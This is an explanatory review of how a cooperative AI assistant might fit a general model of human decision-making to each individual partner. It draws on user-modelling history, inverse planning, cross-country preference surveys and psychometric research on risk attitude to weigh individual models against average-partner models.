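# Fitting a general model of human thinking and preference to each partner of a cooperative AI

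## What does it mean to fit a model of human thinking to one partner?

A machine that works with a person, such as a travel-booking assistant, an algebra tutor or a workshop robot, has to predict what that person will do and judge what would help. People differ in what they want, how much risk they accept, what they can do and what they have learned, so a single model of "the human" fits many of them badly. One proposed remedy is a general model of human decision-making that has the same structure for everyone but includes a set of numbers, the individual parameters (written θ), that vary from person to person. The machine fits this model to each partner, the person it acts with or for, by estimating that person's parameters. Researchers in human-computer interaction, cognitive science and artificial intelligence have worked towards versions of this idea for more than forty years.

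Suppose an assistant is planning the journey home from a conference for two colleagues, Nadia and Tom. One itinerary has a forty-minute connection and arrives before dinner, and the other has a three-hour connection and arrives close to midnight. Nadia takes the forty-minute connection without hesitating, which Tom would never do. What information about them should the assistant have, and in what form?

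### Three designs

One option is to give the assistant no explicit model of the person. Its developers train it on many bookings, complaints and thank-you notes, and it learns to make offers that people tend to like. They write no component to represent Tom's dread of missed flights, though his earlier messages may still change what the assistant offers him. This is a legitimate way to adapt to him. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) counts a prediction about another agent as understanding even when it stays implicit in a learned strategy, as happens in model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and reward without representing what produces the rewards.

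An average-partner model describes the person explicitly, but uses one set of parameters, estimated from a population, for everyone. Much of classical ergonomics works this way. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, gives the example of Fitts' law, under which the time a person needs to move an object to a target grows in proportion to log₂(2A/w), where A is the distance to the target and w is its width. A designer who knows the law makes the buttons bigger, and most people work faster. Rich objected that such results treat users as a homogeneous set. She cited a study of expert text-editor users that suggested minimizing keystrokes, and a study of beginners that suggested using full command words that read like English. An editor halfway between the two would probably suit neither group.

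Fitting a general model to a partner means keeping the explicit description and estimating θ again for that partner. The same equations describe Nadia and Tom, with different values of θ.

This design needs both the shared structure and the individual parameters. Without the shared structure, the assistant can learn about Tom only from his own choices, which may be just a dozen bookings. None of them involved a ferry or a visa deadline, so a record of what he booked can't predict how he would handle either. With the structure, each booking helps the assistant estimate a few parameters, which it can also use to predict what Tom would do about the ferry. Without the individual parameters, the assistant would treat everyone alike.

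There is some early evidence that fitting a general model to an individual helps. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) fitted one model of how people search a computer menu to individual users, adjusting its parameters and keeping its structure fixed. Overall, the individual models, each fitted to one user's data, outperformed a population-level model fitted to a larger dataset. However, menu search is a narrow task, and the population model may have described some users better.

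### Utility, capacities and experience

We can sort the model's parameters into utility, capacities and experience. Utility is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person wants them. Tom, for example, may rank a night in an airport hotel far below a late arrival. Capacities are the limits on a person's perception, memory, planning and movement. Tom may have a bad knee and cross a terminal slowly. Experience is what a person has encountered and learned, and therefore what they believe and know how to do. Tom may have missed a connection at this airport years ago, when it had only one security lane, and may still expect a queue there.

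The same action can come from a person's preferences, the limits of their thinking, or their beliefs. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that pays $130 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Losing $100 might hurt them more than winning $130 would please them. They might have had only five seconds to answer and been unable to work it out. Or they might suspect the coin is weighted, because the last stranger who offered them a coin toss used a weighted one. A wrong turn is just as ambiguous. The driver may like the coast road, may have forgotten the instruction, or may have learned the route before the council closed a junction.

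An assistant may be able to predict a driver's next wrong turn without knowing why the driver made the last one, but it needs to know why in order to help. It should leave the driver who loves the coast road alone, repeat the instruction later for the forgetful driver, and tell the driver with the outdated map about the closure.

### From wants to choices

The standard way to connect wants with choices under uncertainty is expected utility. For each option a, take every outcome s that could follow, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up:

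EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

Suppose that arriving before dinner is worth 100 to both travellers, that arriving late is worth 80, and that the tight connection succeeds 85% of the time. Missing it is worth 40 to Nadia, who would be annoyed, and −100 to Tom, who would be miserable. The tight connection then has an expected utility of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 91 for Nadia and 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (−100) = 70 for Tom. The safe option, which arrives late, is worth 80 to both, so the tight connection is better for Nadia and the safe option is better for Tom.

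If Tom had exactly Nadia's tastes but believed that the connection works only half the time, the sum would be 50 + 20 = 70. It would also be 70 if he had her tastes and accurate beliefs, but a bad knee really did cut his chance of making the connection to a half. Differences in utility, experience and capacity have all led to the same number, so every prediction that depends only on that number will be the same.

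Real people do not always take the option with the highest score. The noisy-rational model (researchers also call it Boltzmann-rational) says that they choose better options more often, with random error:

P(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options a′. The parameter β sets how consistent the person is. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option nearly every time. With β = 0.3, Nadia takes the tight connection about 96% of the time and Tom about 5%. An average-partner model that values a missed connection at −30, midway between Nadia's and Tom's values, scores the tight option at 80.5 and the other at 80, so it wrongly predicts something close to a coin toss for each of them.

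The noise term can only account for random errors. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2021) observe in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that optimal and noisily rational models of a partner both make sense when the rewards are certain, say $100 against $130, but that most real choices involve risk. Someone who turns down every tight connection is not making random errors. If the model has Tom's utilities wrong, lowering β will make him look erratic when he is extremely predictable.

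A trip also involves more than one choice. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation: when to leave for the airport, whether to check a bag, what to do if the first flight is late. Often the person cannot see the situation in full. Tom at the gate does not know whether the incoming aircraft is on time. Mathematicians describe this as a partially observable decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions and their likely effects, the observations that give partial evidence of the state, and the utilities. The person acts on a belief b, a probability for each state, and revises it after each observation o. In the simplest case, where the state itself stays fixed, the revision is

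b′(s) ∝ P(o | s) · b(s)

where ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. The policy becomes a rule from beliefs to actions, π(a | b).

A person's capacities and experience enter the mathematics here, since someone who forgets half of the announcements will hold a different belief from someone who remembers them all. *More Than Irrational* (2025) studies this case. The AI has a model of the environment but does not know the user's memory capacity, so it has to infer both that capacity and the user's current beliefs while the user acts. An action that looks irrational can then turn out to be sensible given the user's faulty memory.

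The machine's own inference about the person follows the same logic one level up. It starts from a prior, the probability it gives to each value of θ before it has seen the person do anything, and moves to a posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose one traveller in five is like Tom and the rest are like Nadia. A new customer refuses a tight connection. Tom-like travellers do that 95% of the time and Nadia-like ones about 4%, so the probability that the customer is Tom-like rises from 20% to about 87%. If people were much noisier, with β = 0.03, the same refusal would raise it only to 26%. How fast a machine can learn about a partner therefore depends heavily on how consistent it assumes people are. However many such refusals it saw, the assistant could not tell whether this customer hates airport hotels, distrusts the timetable or has a bad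 knee, because all three give the refusal the same probability. To tell them apart, it needs a different kind of observation, such as whether the customer changes their mind when it offers a lift across the terminal.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of this idea is user modelling, a branch of human-computer interaction. The *Preface* (1988) to a collection on the subject dates the field to either 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began to publish on the intentions behind what people type to a machine, or 1979, when Elaine Rich presented Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes how Grundy began with a stereotype of "any person", which assigned middling values on almost every trait with very low confidence. It then added further stereotypes based on the user's first name or the words users chose to describe themselves.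 Each guess had a confidence rating, so that specific evidence could override a weak assumption.

That is recognisably a prior and an update, though the ratings were not probabilities in a model of choice. A Grundy profile lists traits that matter for novels, but not how a person with those traits weighs one option against another, so it can't help choose a flight for the same person. Rich considered individual models worthwhile only if the users vary and the system is flexible enough to treat them differently. For a homogeneous group, she thought it more efficient to build in one typical user.

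Rich's later paper explains why a machine should infer most of this instead of asking. People dislike questionnaires and don't describe themselves reliably. A student, for example, can't list his own false beliefs. So the system should start with a model based on what it knows about its community of users and revise it until it fits the individual, putting most of the effort into frequent users.

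Human-computer interaction has since moved from describing traits towards explaining behaviour. Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, trace a shift from asking how the mind processes information, as Card, Moran and Newell did in 1983, to asking how people adapt to the limits of their own cognition, the device and the environment. The shift matters for cooperation. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that a cooperative machine must predict how its partner will change in response to what the machine does, as well as estimate the partner's state. If the assistant starts booking three-hour connections, Tom may stop leaving early for the airport. A model of why he had his past habits might predict that change, but a list of the habits would not. Howes and colleagues propose using computational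 rationality, the theory that people choose the best behaviour available to them given their goals, limits and surroundings.

Cognitive science approached the problem by asking how people interpret each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs back. Observers immediately form theories about why. The paper proposes that observers have a model of how a roughly rational agent plans towards a goal, and use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the agent's actions to the goals that would make them likely. In the experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes, then judged where the figures were heading or predicted what they would do next. The models assumed that each figure knew the whole maze, received a small penalty for every step, and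 chose its actions with some randomness, set by a parameter β. Models of this kind predicted people's judgments with considerable accuracy.

The experiments test whether the model matches what human observers infer, not whether those observers, or a machine built the same way, infer correctly. Because the figures knew the whole maze, the model also never had to distinguish a wrong belief from an odd goal. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed. Many combinations of mental states fit a few observed steps, so choosing among them requires strong prior assumptions.

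People also seem to judge one another along continuous scales. In *Preference Learning in Repeated Dictator Games* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants watched others divide payoffs between themselves and someone else, and predicted the next division. A Bayesian model with continuous parameters for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt accounted for participants' learning better than Bayesian models that sorted others into types. This suggests that, at least in a very simple game, human partners use something closer to an individual θ than to Grundy's stereotypes.

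The third root is the cooperative AI agenda, which Dafoe and colleagues set out as research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The first capability they list for this is understanding, followed by communication, commitment and institutions. They define an agent as understanding when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or what contributes to that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. They also include recursive beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe, including what they believe about oneself.

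Their first illustration is a small game between two researchers who are choosing a problem to work on. Column strictly prefers problem C. Row is happy with either problem, as long as they work on it together. The payoffs, with Row's first, are these:

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. But suppose Row knows nothing of Column's preferences and treats the two choices as equally likely. Then C is worth 0.45 to Row and D is worth 0.5, so Row picks D, Column picks C, and each ends up with less than they could have had, though neither is hostile or stupid. Knowing one fact about Column's utility would have let Row avoid this, without observing any of Column's past behaviour.

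This is a decent argument for explicit models, and Dafoe and colleagues extend it. In principle, knowing another agent's full strategy would be enough for cooperation. But the space of strategies is far too large to learn from behaviour, and agents may have reasons to disguise theirs, so it is often better to learn the causes of behaviour instead. They acknowledge that an imperfectly learned model introduces its own errors, and that people probably cannot fully state their preferences about broad matters and may not have conscious access to them. Some of the research they describe therefore makes the person an active participant who is disposed to help the machine learn, as in assistance games, where the machine pursues the person's utility without knowing it at the start.

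*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct recent statement of the programme. It argues that a good "thought partner" should understand its user, be understandable to its user, and share with the user an accurate picture of the world. Understanding the user means taking account of their goals, plans, possibly false beliefs and limited resources, so that the machine treats an expert differently from a child. The paper's central claim is that engineers should build these properties in explicitly, with Bayesian models of the person and the world, rather than count on them to emerge from ever larger models trained on human text and feedback.

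WatChat, one of their cases, answers programmers who ask why a program gave a surprising result. It searches for the misunderstanding of the programming language that would have led the programmer to expect a different result, then explains what to correct. In the terms used above, it infers experience. CLIPS, another of their cases, is a system for following instructions that infers a shared goal from what a cook does and says. For example, if a cook who is kneading dough asks for the vegetables to be prepared, the goal is probably pizza.

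This is limited evidence against the design with no explicit model. Collins and colleagues present their cases as demonstrations of potential, and they concede that no system yet meets their criteria for medicine. Their judgment that language models do not robustly reason about other minds dates from July 2024 and concerns the models of that time. The designs also overlap, since CLIPS itself uses a language model to estimate how probable an instruction is under each possible intention.

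The explicit models are also incomplete. In a follow-up paper, *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026) find that existing models of other minds cover limited sets of beliefs and goals over short encounters, while models of joint action usually assume that two people want to finish one task as quickly as possible. People who work together for years also care about fairness, learning and enjoying the work. Over time, they will come to care about some things that no one included as model parameters at the start.

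## How much do people differ in risk attitude and other preferences?

Rich's condition for individual models was that users vary. Such models also add little if easily known facts, such as nationality or age, already predict the differences. The best-studied case is risk attitude, which is how a person's valuation of an uncertain prospect departs from its expected value. Suppose a gamble pays $300 on heads and nothing on tails, for an expected value of $150. Someone who values the gamble exactly as much as a sure $100 has a certainty equivalent of $100. They are risk-averse because $100 is below $150. Someone with a certainty equivalent of $170 would be risk-seeking.

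### Within countries and between them

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured risk attitude and five other dispositions in 80,000 people from 76 countries, which are home to about 90% of the world's population. Their Global Preference Survey was part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll and used a representative sample of about 1,000 people in most countries.

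To measure risk attitude, interviewers offered each respondent five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a fixed prize. If the respondent took the gamble, the next sure payment was larger, and if not, it was smaller. The five choices have 32 possible outcomes, enough to roughly estimate the respondent's certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment they value as much as the gamble. Respondents also rated, on an 11-point scale, how willing they were to take risks in general.

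The patience questions followed the same pattern, with respondents choosing between money today and more money in twelve months. For altruism, respondents said how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate. For positive reciprocity, they said which thank-you present they would give a stranger who had taken them to their destination when they were lost. For negative reciprocity, they rated how willing they were to take revenge or punish unfairness. Trust was measured by a single rating of whether other people have only the best intentions. Trust is at least partly a belief, as Falk and colleagues acknowledge, so it belongs as much to experience as to utility.

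People lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question carelessly, so the team had first run experiments in Germany in which people made choices with real incentives. They tried many question wordings, kept those that best predicted the choices, and used the same analysis to set the weights for combining the answers. In the risk score, the five gambles count for 47% and the self-rating for 53%. These weights don't measure how accurately the answers predict the choices.

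Falk and colleagues then split the variation in each score into differences between country averages and differences among people in the same country:

| Disposition | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |

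Average preferences differ between countries. In risk taking, the averages differ significantly for 78% of all pairs of countries, and the ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East. But two people from the same country usually differ by far more than two country averages do.

Some of that spread within countries is measurement error, since a person who answers carelessly looks like a person with unusual tastes. Falk and colleagues calculate that the between-country shares would roughly triple, to 27% for risk taking and about 40% for patience, if the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions were as low as 0.33. They consider 0.33 very conservative and regard 0.5 to 0.6 as typical for single questions like theirs. At those correlations, the shares would only about double.

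Sex and age don't help much either. Women score 0.17 standard deviations lower than men on risk taking. The difference runs in the same direction in 95% of the countries, but it is nearly useless for guessing about one person. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time. Age is slightly more informative. The survey's estimates imply that a 65-year-old scores just under half a standard deviation below a 25-year-old, so the younger person would be more willing to take risks about 63% of the time.

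A regression that combines country, sex, age and self-rated maths skill accounts for 17% of the variance in risk taking. Using that information would reduce a machine's typical error in guessing a person's score by about 9%. The true preference may be somewhat easier to predict than the score, which includes noise. Some of the patterns also differ between countries. Patience peaks in middle age in the richer countries of the OECD, but declines steadily with age elsewhere. So a booking assistant that knew only Tom's nationality, age and sex would start with a slightly better estimate of his preferences than of a complete stranger's, but would still have nearly everything to learn about them.

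### Three ways to measure risk attitude

To learn the rest, the machine needs some measurement of Tom himself. Researchers have used three kinds.

In what psychologists call propensity measures, people describe how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in an area such as health or driving. Frequency measures count risky acts, such as cigarettes smoked per day or drinks in the past week. In behavioural measures, everyone does the same task and researchers record their choices. The task may be a series of lotteries, or a simulated balloon game in which each pump earns the player a little money, but the player loses the money if the balloon bursts. Economists have mostly relied on behavioural measures, because participants can win or lose real money, while psychologists have mostly used the other two.

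All three measures also reflect things other than risk attitude. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* that people without cars have little opportunity to drive recklessly, and that heavy drinking may reflect addiction more than appetite for risk. Choices between lotteries depend partly on how well someone handles numbers. A self-rating depends on how the person interprets the question and which episodes come to mind.

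A travel assistant's booking log is closest to a frequency measure because it records how often Tom has accepted a tight connection. But his employer may have chosen half of those flights.

### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

If these methods all measured the same thing, people who scored as bold on one would tend to score as bold on the others. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), with 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each participant spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 self-descriptions, eight frequency measures and nine behavioural measures.

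The correlations were low. On average, self-descriptions correlated with each other at 0.20, frequency measures at 0.18 and behavioural measures at 0.08. Self-descriptions correlated with behavioural measures at an average of 0.06. Frey and colleagues also ranked the participants on each behavioural measure and averaged each person's ranks. The average ranks were almost what random ranking would have produced.

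They then looked for common causes behind the scores, with what statisticians call a bifactor model. It treats the score of person i on measure m as a sum:

score(i, m) = a(m) · R(i) + b(m) · F(i) + remainder

R is a general factor that can affect every measure, F stands for whichever specific factors affect that measure, and the weights a and b are the strengths of these effects. The analysis yielded seven specific factors, covering health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries.

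All the factors together explained 31% of the variance in the 39 measures, whereas comparable models of intelligence tests explain around 50%. R, the general factor, accounted for 61% of that 31%, or about 19% of the variance in an average measure. It accounted for almost none of the variance in the behavioural measures. When Frey and colleagues applied a stricter standard for including measures, only 13 of the 39 met it, and none of those was behavioural.

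R is, however, very stable. After six months, 109 participants repeated the measures, and their R scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.85. Single measures were less stable, with average correlations of 0.68 for self-descriptions, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural ones. The specific factors were also less stable than R. According to Tisdall, MacNiven and colleagues (2024), in *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components of human risk preference*, impulsivity reached 0.7, and only the lottery factor did not exceed 0.5. Combining several lottery tasks into one factor should have averaged out some of the noise, but it helped so little that Frey and colleagues suspect the factor captures a passing state more than a lasting trait.

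The sample contained no older people and no extreme risk-takers, so R may look different in the general population. R is also based almost entirely on self-reports.

### How stable are the measures?

Bagaïni and colleagues assembled a much larger and more varied body of evidence, with 358 measures from 33 long-running panels and 579,114 respondents. They wanted to separate random error from real change, because a low correlation between two occasions could come from either. Their model for the correlation after t years is

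r(t) = rel × (change × (stab^t − 1) + 1)

Here rel is reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. The parameter change is the share of those reliable differences that can shift over time, and stab is how much of the shifting part carries over from one year to the next. For example, with the invented values rel = 0.6, change = 0.5 and stab = 0.8, the correlation starts at 0.60 rather than 1 only because of random error. As people change, it falls to 0.40 after five years and eventually levels off at 0.30.

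Mean reliability was 0.61 for self-description, 0.60 for frequency and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks such as cheating. Among the behavioural measures, investment tasks were the most reliable, at only 0.33. A reliability of 0.25 means that three-quarters of the variation between people on a task is noise. This is much lower than the 0.46 in Basel and Berlin, even though six months of real change would also have lowered that figure. Perhaps a daylong laboratory session measures people more carefully than a panel survey does.

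The correlations for self-description and frequency fell substantially as the interval between measurements grew, though some long-term stability remained. Those for behavioural measures declined less, but little of the variation in these measures was reliable to begin with. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old. Drinking, smoking and drug use followed a similar pattern, whereas risky driving and unethical behaviour were less stable overall and changed more in young adulthood and midlife. The stability of behavioural measures did not vary noticeably with age, and stability differed little between men and women on any kind of measure. A machine's estimate of a 22-year-old's risk attitude is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than its estimate for a 45-year-old, at least if the estimate came from self-description.

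Agreement between measures was low here too, with an average correlation of 0.17 between any two. The average was 0.41 among self-descriptions, 0.21 among frequency measures and 0.20 among behavioural measures. Between measures of different kinds, the averages were about 0.1 or less.

Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures*, cite work by Grüner and colleagues that used two lottery tasks and a self-rating to classify people as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Any two of the three methods put only 55% to 56% of participants in the same category. If Tom's assistant used one method and his bank used another, there would be a nearly 50% chance that they classified him differently.

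### One trait or several?

In 2018, Mata, Frey and colleagues wrote that risk preference may be a single trait that affects every part of life, or several traits that each affect one part, such as money, health or recreation.

The single-trait reading is that risk attitude is real but the instruments measure it badly. The stability of R is the best evidence for this reading. *Beyond money* reports that general risk attitudes explained more of the differences in people's financial choices, made with real incentives, than domain-specific attitudes did. The Global Preference Survey also found that people with high risk scores were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, which have little in common except risk. The lottery tasks may be too artificial, too short and too dependent on arithmetic to reveal the trait.

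But noise can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the more reliable measures would agree with one another much better than the unreliable ones. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, compared with 11.2% for whether the two measures concerned the same domain and 7.5% for whether they were of the same kind. When Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for low reliability, the gap between the behavioural measures and the rest remained.

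These results favour the other reading, that "risk attitude" is one name for several dispositions. Someone can ride a motorcycle and keep all their savings in a deposit account without being inconsistent. Brain imaging gives this reading some further support. Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2020), in *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, scanned 116 participants from the Basel–Berlin study while they played the balloon game and chose whether to accept gambles. Across the group, both tasks raised activity in some of the same regions. But whether greater brain activity went with more or less risk taking depended on the task and the measure of risk taking.

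Separate risk attitudes for different domains don't explain why the behavioural measures agree so little. Nearly all of these measures are about money, so they should agree well if people have a distinct financial risk attitude, but they correlate with one another at only 0.20 in the meta-analysis and 0.08 in Basel and Berlin.

A third possibility, which *Beyond money* attributes to Weber and colleagues, is that people's beliefs about how much risk they face vary from one domain to the next, but their attitude toward the risk they see stays the same. A person who worries mainly about rules they don't understand may find a casino more frightening than a parachute, while someone who worries about physical injury will find the parachute more frightening. This idea is attractive for anyone building a machine partner because it explains much of the apparent inconsistency by a person's experience,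 which the machine can ask about, rather than by their utility.

On balance, the evidence supports a general risk-taking trait, along with sizeable differences between domains. The trait shows up in how people describe themselves and, more faintly, in the risks they report taking. Choices between laboratory gambles mostly reflect something else. In research on impulsivity, a related trait, people's descriptions of themselves match what others say about them and predict outcomes such as drug use. Frey and colleagues reasonably cite this in response to the objection that self-descriptions might agree with one another merely because people have a consistent self-image.

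### What this means for a single risk parameter

A developer might want to give each partner one risk parameter and use it everywhere. Financial firms already do something like this when they ask clients how willing they are to take risks before selling them investments.

If risk attitude is a single trait, the plan to fit a general model to each partner is sound, provided that the machine gathers varied evidence. It should ask the partner directly, look at several areas of their life and avoid drawing conclusions from a few gambles. Once it has a good estimate, it can use it for travel, savings and medical decisions, and revisit it only occasionally.

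If risk attitude is several dispositions rather than one, the plan would lead the machine to make mistakes with high confidence. Tom's refusal of tight connections would be weak evidence of how he wants to invest his pension, and the machine would need a separate parameter for each domain.

A sensible design can hedge between them by copying the structure that Frey and colleagues found:

attitude in this domain = general attitude + adjustment for this domain

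When Tom first asks about his pension, the machine starts from his general attitude to risk and treats the adjustment for pensions as highly uncertain. It then refines its estimate of the adjustment as he makes decisions about the pension. If risk attitude really is a single trait, the adjustments will stay near zero and the machine will have lost little by allowing for them.

Even so, more data won't fix the mismatch between R and the risk parameter in most mathematical models of choice. That parameter describes how someone trades a sure amount against a gamble, which the lottery tasks measure and R barely captures. Even if Tom honestly rates his willingness to take risks at 3 out of 10, the machine can't work out his certainty equivalent for a coin toss from that rating. It would do better to estimate the parameter from decisions like those it has to predict.

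Real decisions also rarely come with stated probabilities. Nobody tells Tom the odds that he will make his connection. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85% of participants kept the same preference over two months when they knew the odds, but only 57% did when the odds were vague. A parameter that a machine estimates from gambles with known odds may therefore look steadier than the partner's behaviour at an airport really is.

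### How well do people judge one another?

A machine that reads risk attitudes imperfectly can still be useful, and how well people read them is one standard for comparison. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in two German surveys to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and then to explain in their own words what they had thought of. Respondents mostly recalled familiar risks they had chosen to take, such as an investment, a move or a bicycle ride in traffic. Among those who mentioned an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and 2% one they had avoided.

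Nine readers then guessed the ratings from these short texts alone, with three readers for each text. Their average guess correlated at 0.27 with the respondent's own rating. The readers agreed with one another moderately well, and they were more accurate when they felt more confident. Their guesses erred towards the middle of the scale, too high for cautious people and too low for bold ones, which is reasonable with so little evidence.

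A correlation of 0.27 means that the guesses explained about 7% of the variation in the ratings. That is a low standard for a machine to meet, and it comes from strangers who had read only a few sentences. People who know someone personally probably do better. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which reports by people who knew the subjects correlated at about 0.5 with the subjects' descriptions of themselves, but at only about 0.1 with their performance on behavioural tasks. If risk attitude works similarly, an assistant could know Tom as well as his friends do and still have little idea which gamble he would pick in a laboratory.

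## What is lost by treating every partner as the average person?

A machine that reads its partner's risk attitude poorly could stop trying and treat everyone as average. How much that costs depends on the decision. Suppose an assistant has to choose for its partner between 50 points for sure and a 50% chance of 130 points. The partner's utility for x points is x^a, and only the exponent a differs between people. With a = 1, every extra point is worth as much as the one before, so the partner is risk-neutral. With a below 1, extra points are worth less and less, so the partner is cautious. The certainty equivalent c of the gamble solves c^a = 0.5 × 130^a, which gives

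c = 130 × 0.5^(1/a)

The assistant should gamble for a risk-neutral partner, whose c is 65, but take the 50 points for a cautious partner with a = 0.5, whose c is 32.5.

Now suppose that half the partners are cautious and half are risk-neutral, and that the assistant treats them all as the average partner. The mean exponent is 0.75, which makes the gamble worth 51.6. That is just over 50, so the assistant gambles for everyone. The cautious partners get a gamble worth 32.5 to them when they could have had 50.

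| Policy | Loss to a cautious partner | Loss to a risk-neutral partner | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for everyone (average-partner model) | 17.5 | 0 | 8.75 |
| Take the 50 points for everyone | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Choose what each partner prefers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant would do better to ignore its model and take the 50 points for everyone, so the average parameter doesn't even lead to the best common policy. This happens because c rises more and more slowly as a grows from 0.5 to 1, which makes the certainty equivalent at the average exponent higher than the average of the two certainty equivalents. A policy that has to serve everybody should depend on the average of the two certainty equivalents, which is 48.75 and therefore below 50.

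Using the average parameter leads to the worse common policy only when between about 46% and 55% of partners are cautious. If one partner in ten is cautious, the best common policy is to gamble for everyone, with a mean loss of 1.75 points, but the cautious partners bear all of that loss.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

The mean losses in the table combine the points of cautious and risk-neutral people, which assumes that a point matters equally to both. People's choices can't establish this, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would not change their preferences among gambles.

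The choice of scale can reverse the result. Averaging the raw utilities x^a instead of the points makes the mean loss 0.69 for the gamble and 7.5 for the sure option, only because x is larger than its square root. If utilities are scaled so that 130 points are worth 1 to everyone, the losses are nearly tied, at 0.060 for the gamble and 0.058 for the sure option.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a classic argument to justify training a language model on the sum of its users' utilities. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both obey the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. Someone still has to decide how to scale each person's utility before adding.

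If the assistant gives each partner the option they prefer, nobody is worse off than under either common policy. So the case for fitting a model to each partner doesn't depend on the scale, though the size of the benefit does.

### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

Later research on risk in human-robot collaboration builds on three experiments by Kwon and colleagues, who compared the noisy-rational model of the human partner with one they call risk-aware. The risk-aware model is based on prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains.

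The first experiment was an online survey of 30 people, who imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, while stopping would bring a fine for returning the car late. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. Some questions gave no odds, some stated them, and some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars. Participants had eight seconds to answer in one round and unlimited time in another. Most people chose to stop in every condition, although driving on had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5%.

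The noisy-rational model can't represent that pattern, because it can predict at most half of people choosing the worse option. Kwon and colleagues scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each option, so lower scores are better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the noisy-rational model's mismatch was typically about eleven times as large. The risk-aware model's advantage came from the 5% condition. At 95%, where stopping was the better choice, the models did not differ significantly.

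In the second experiment, 50 people answered online questions about stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21 points. After learning the odds from videos, a large majority chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model −1.3.

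That gap is less impressive than it looks. The risk-aware model has six adjustable parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested it on the same choices they had used to fit it, so it only had to match one proportion. The people who chose the stable tower also gave up only one point in expectation, so their choice was a small mistake at most.

The third experiment tested whether better predictions lead to better teamwork. Ten people from Stanford built towers with a real robot arm, which had to predict which cups its partner would take and stay out of the way. After ten practice rounds, each participant built one tower with the noisy-rational robot and one with the risk-aware robot. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup its partner wanted and then had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, participants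 finished sooner, the arm travelled a shorter distance, and participants rated the robot as more efficient, all significant differences. Participants also tended to prefer working with the risk-aware robot, but that result fell just short of significance (p < 0.07). It also scored higher on the remaining ratings, but not significantly.

This is decent evidence for modelling risk but not for modelling each person, because Kwon and colleagues fitted these models to everyone's choices together. The risk-aware robot therefore still uses a model of the average partner, though a better one. Predicting the stable tower for everyone would have been wrong in a quarter of the laboratory trials.

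### Risk attitudes fitted to individuals

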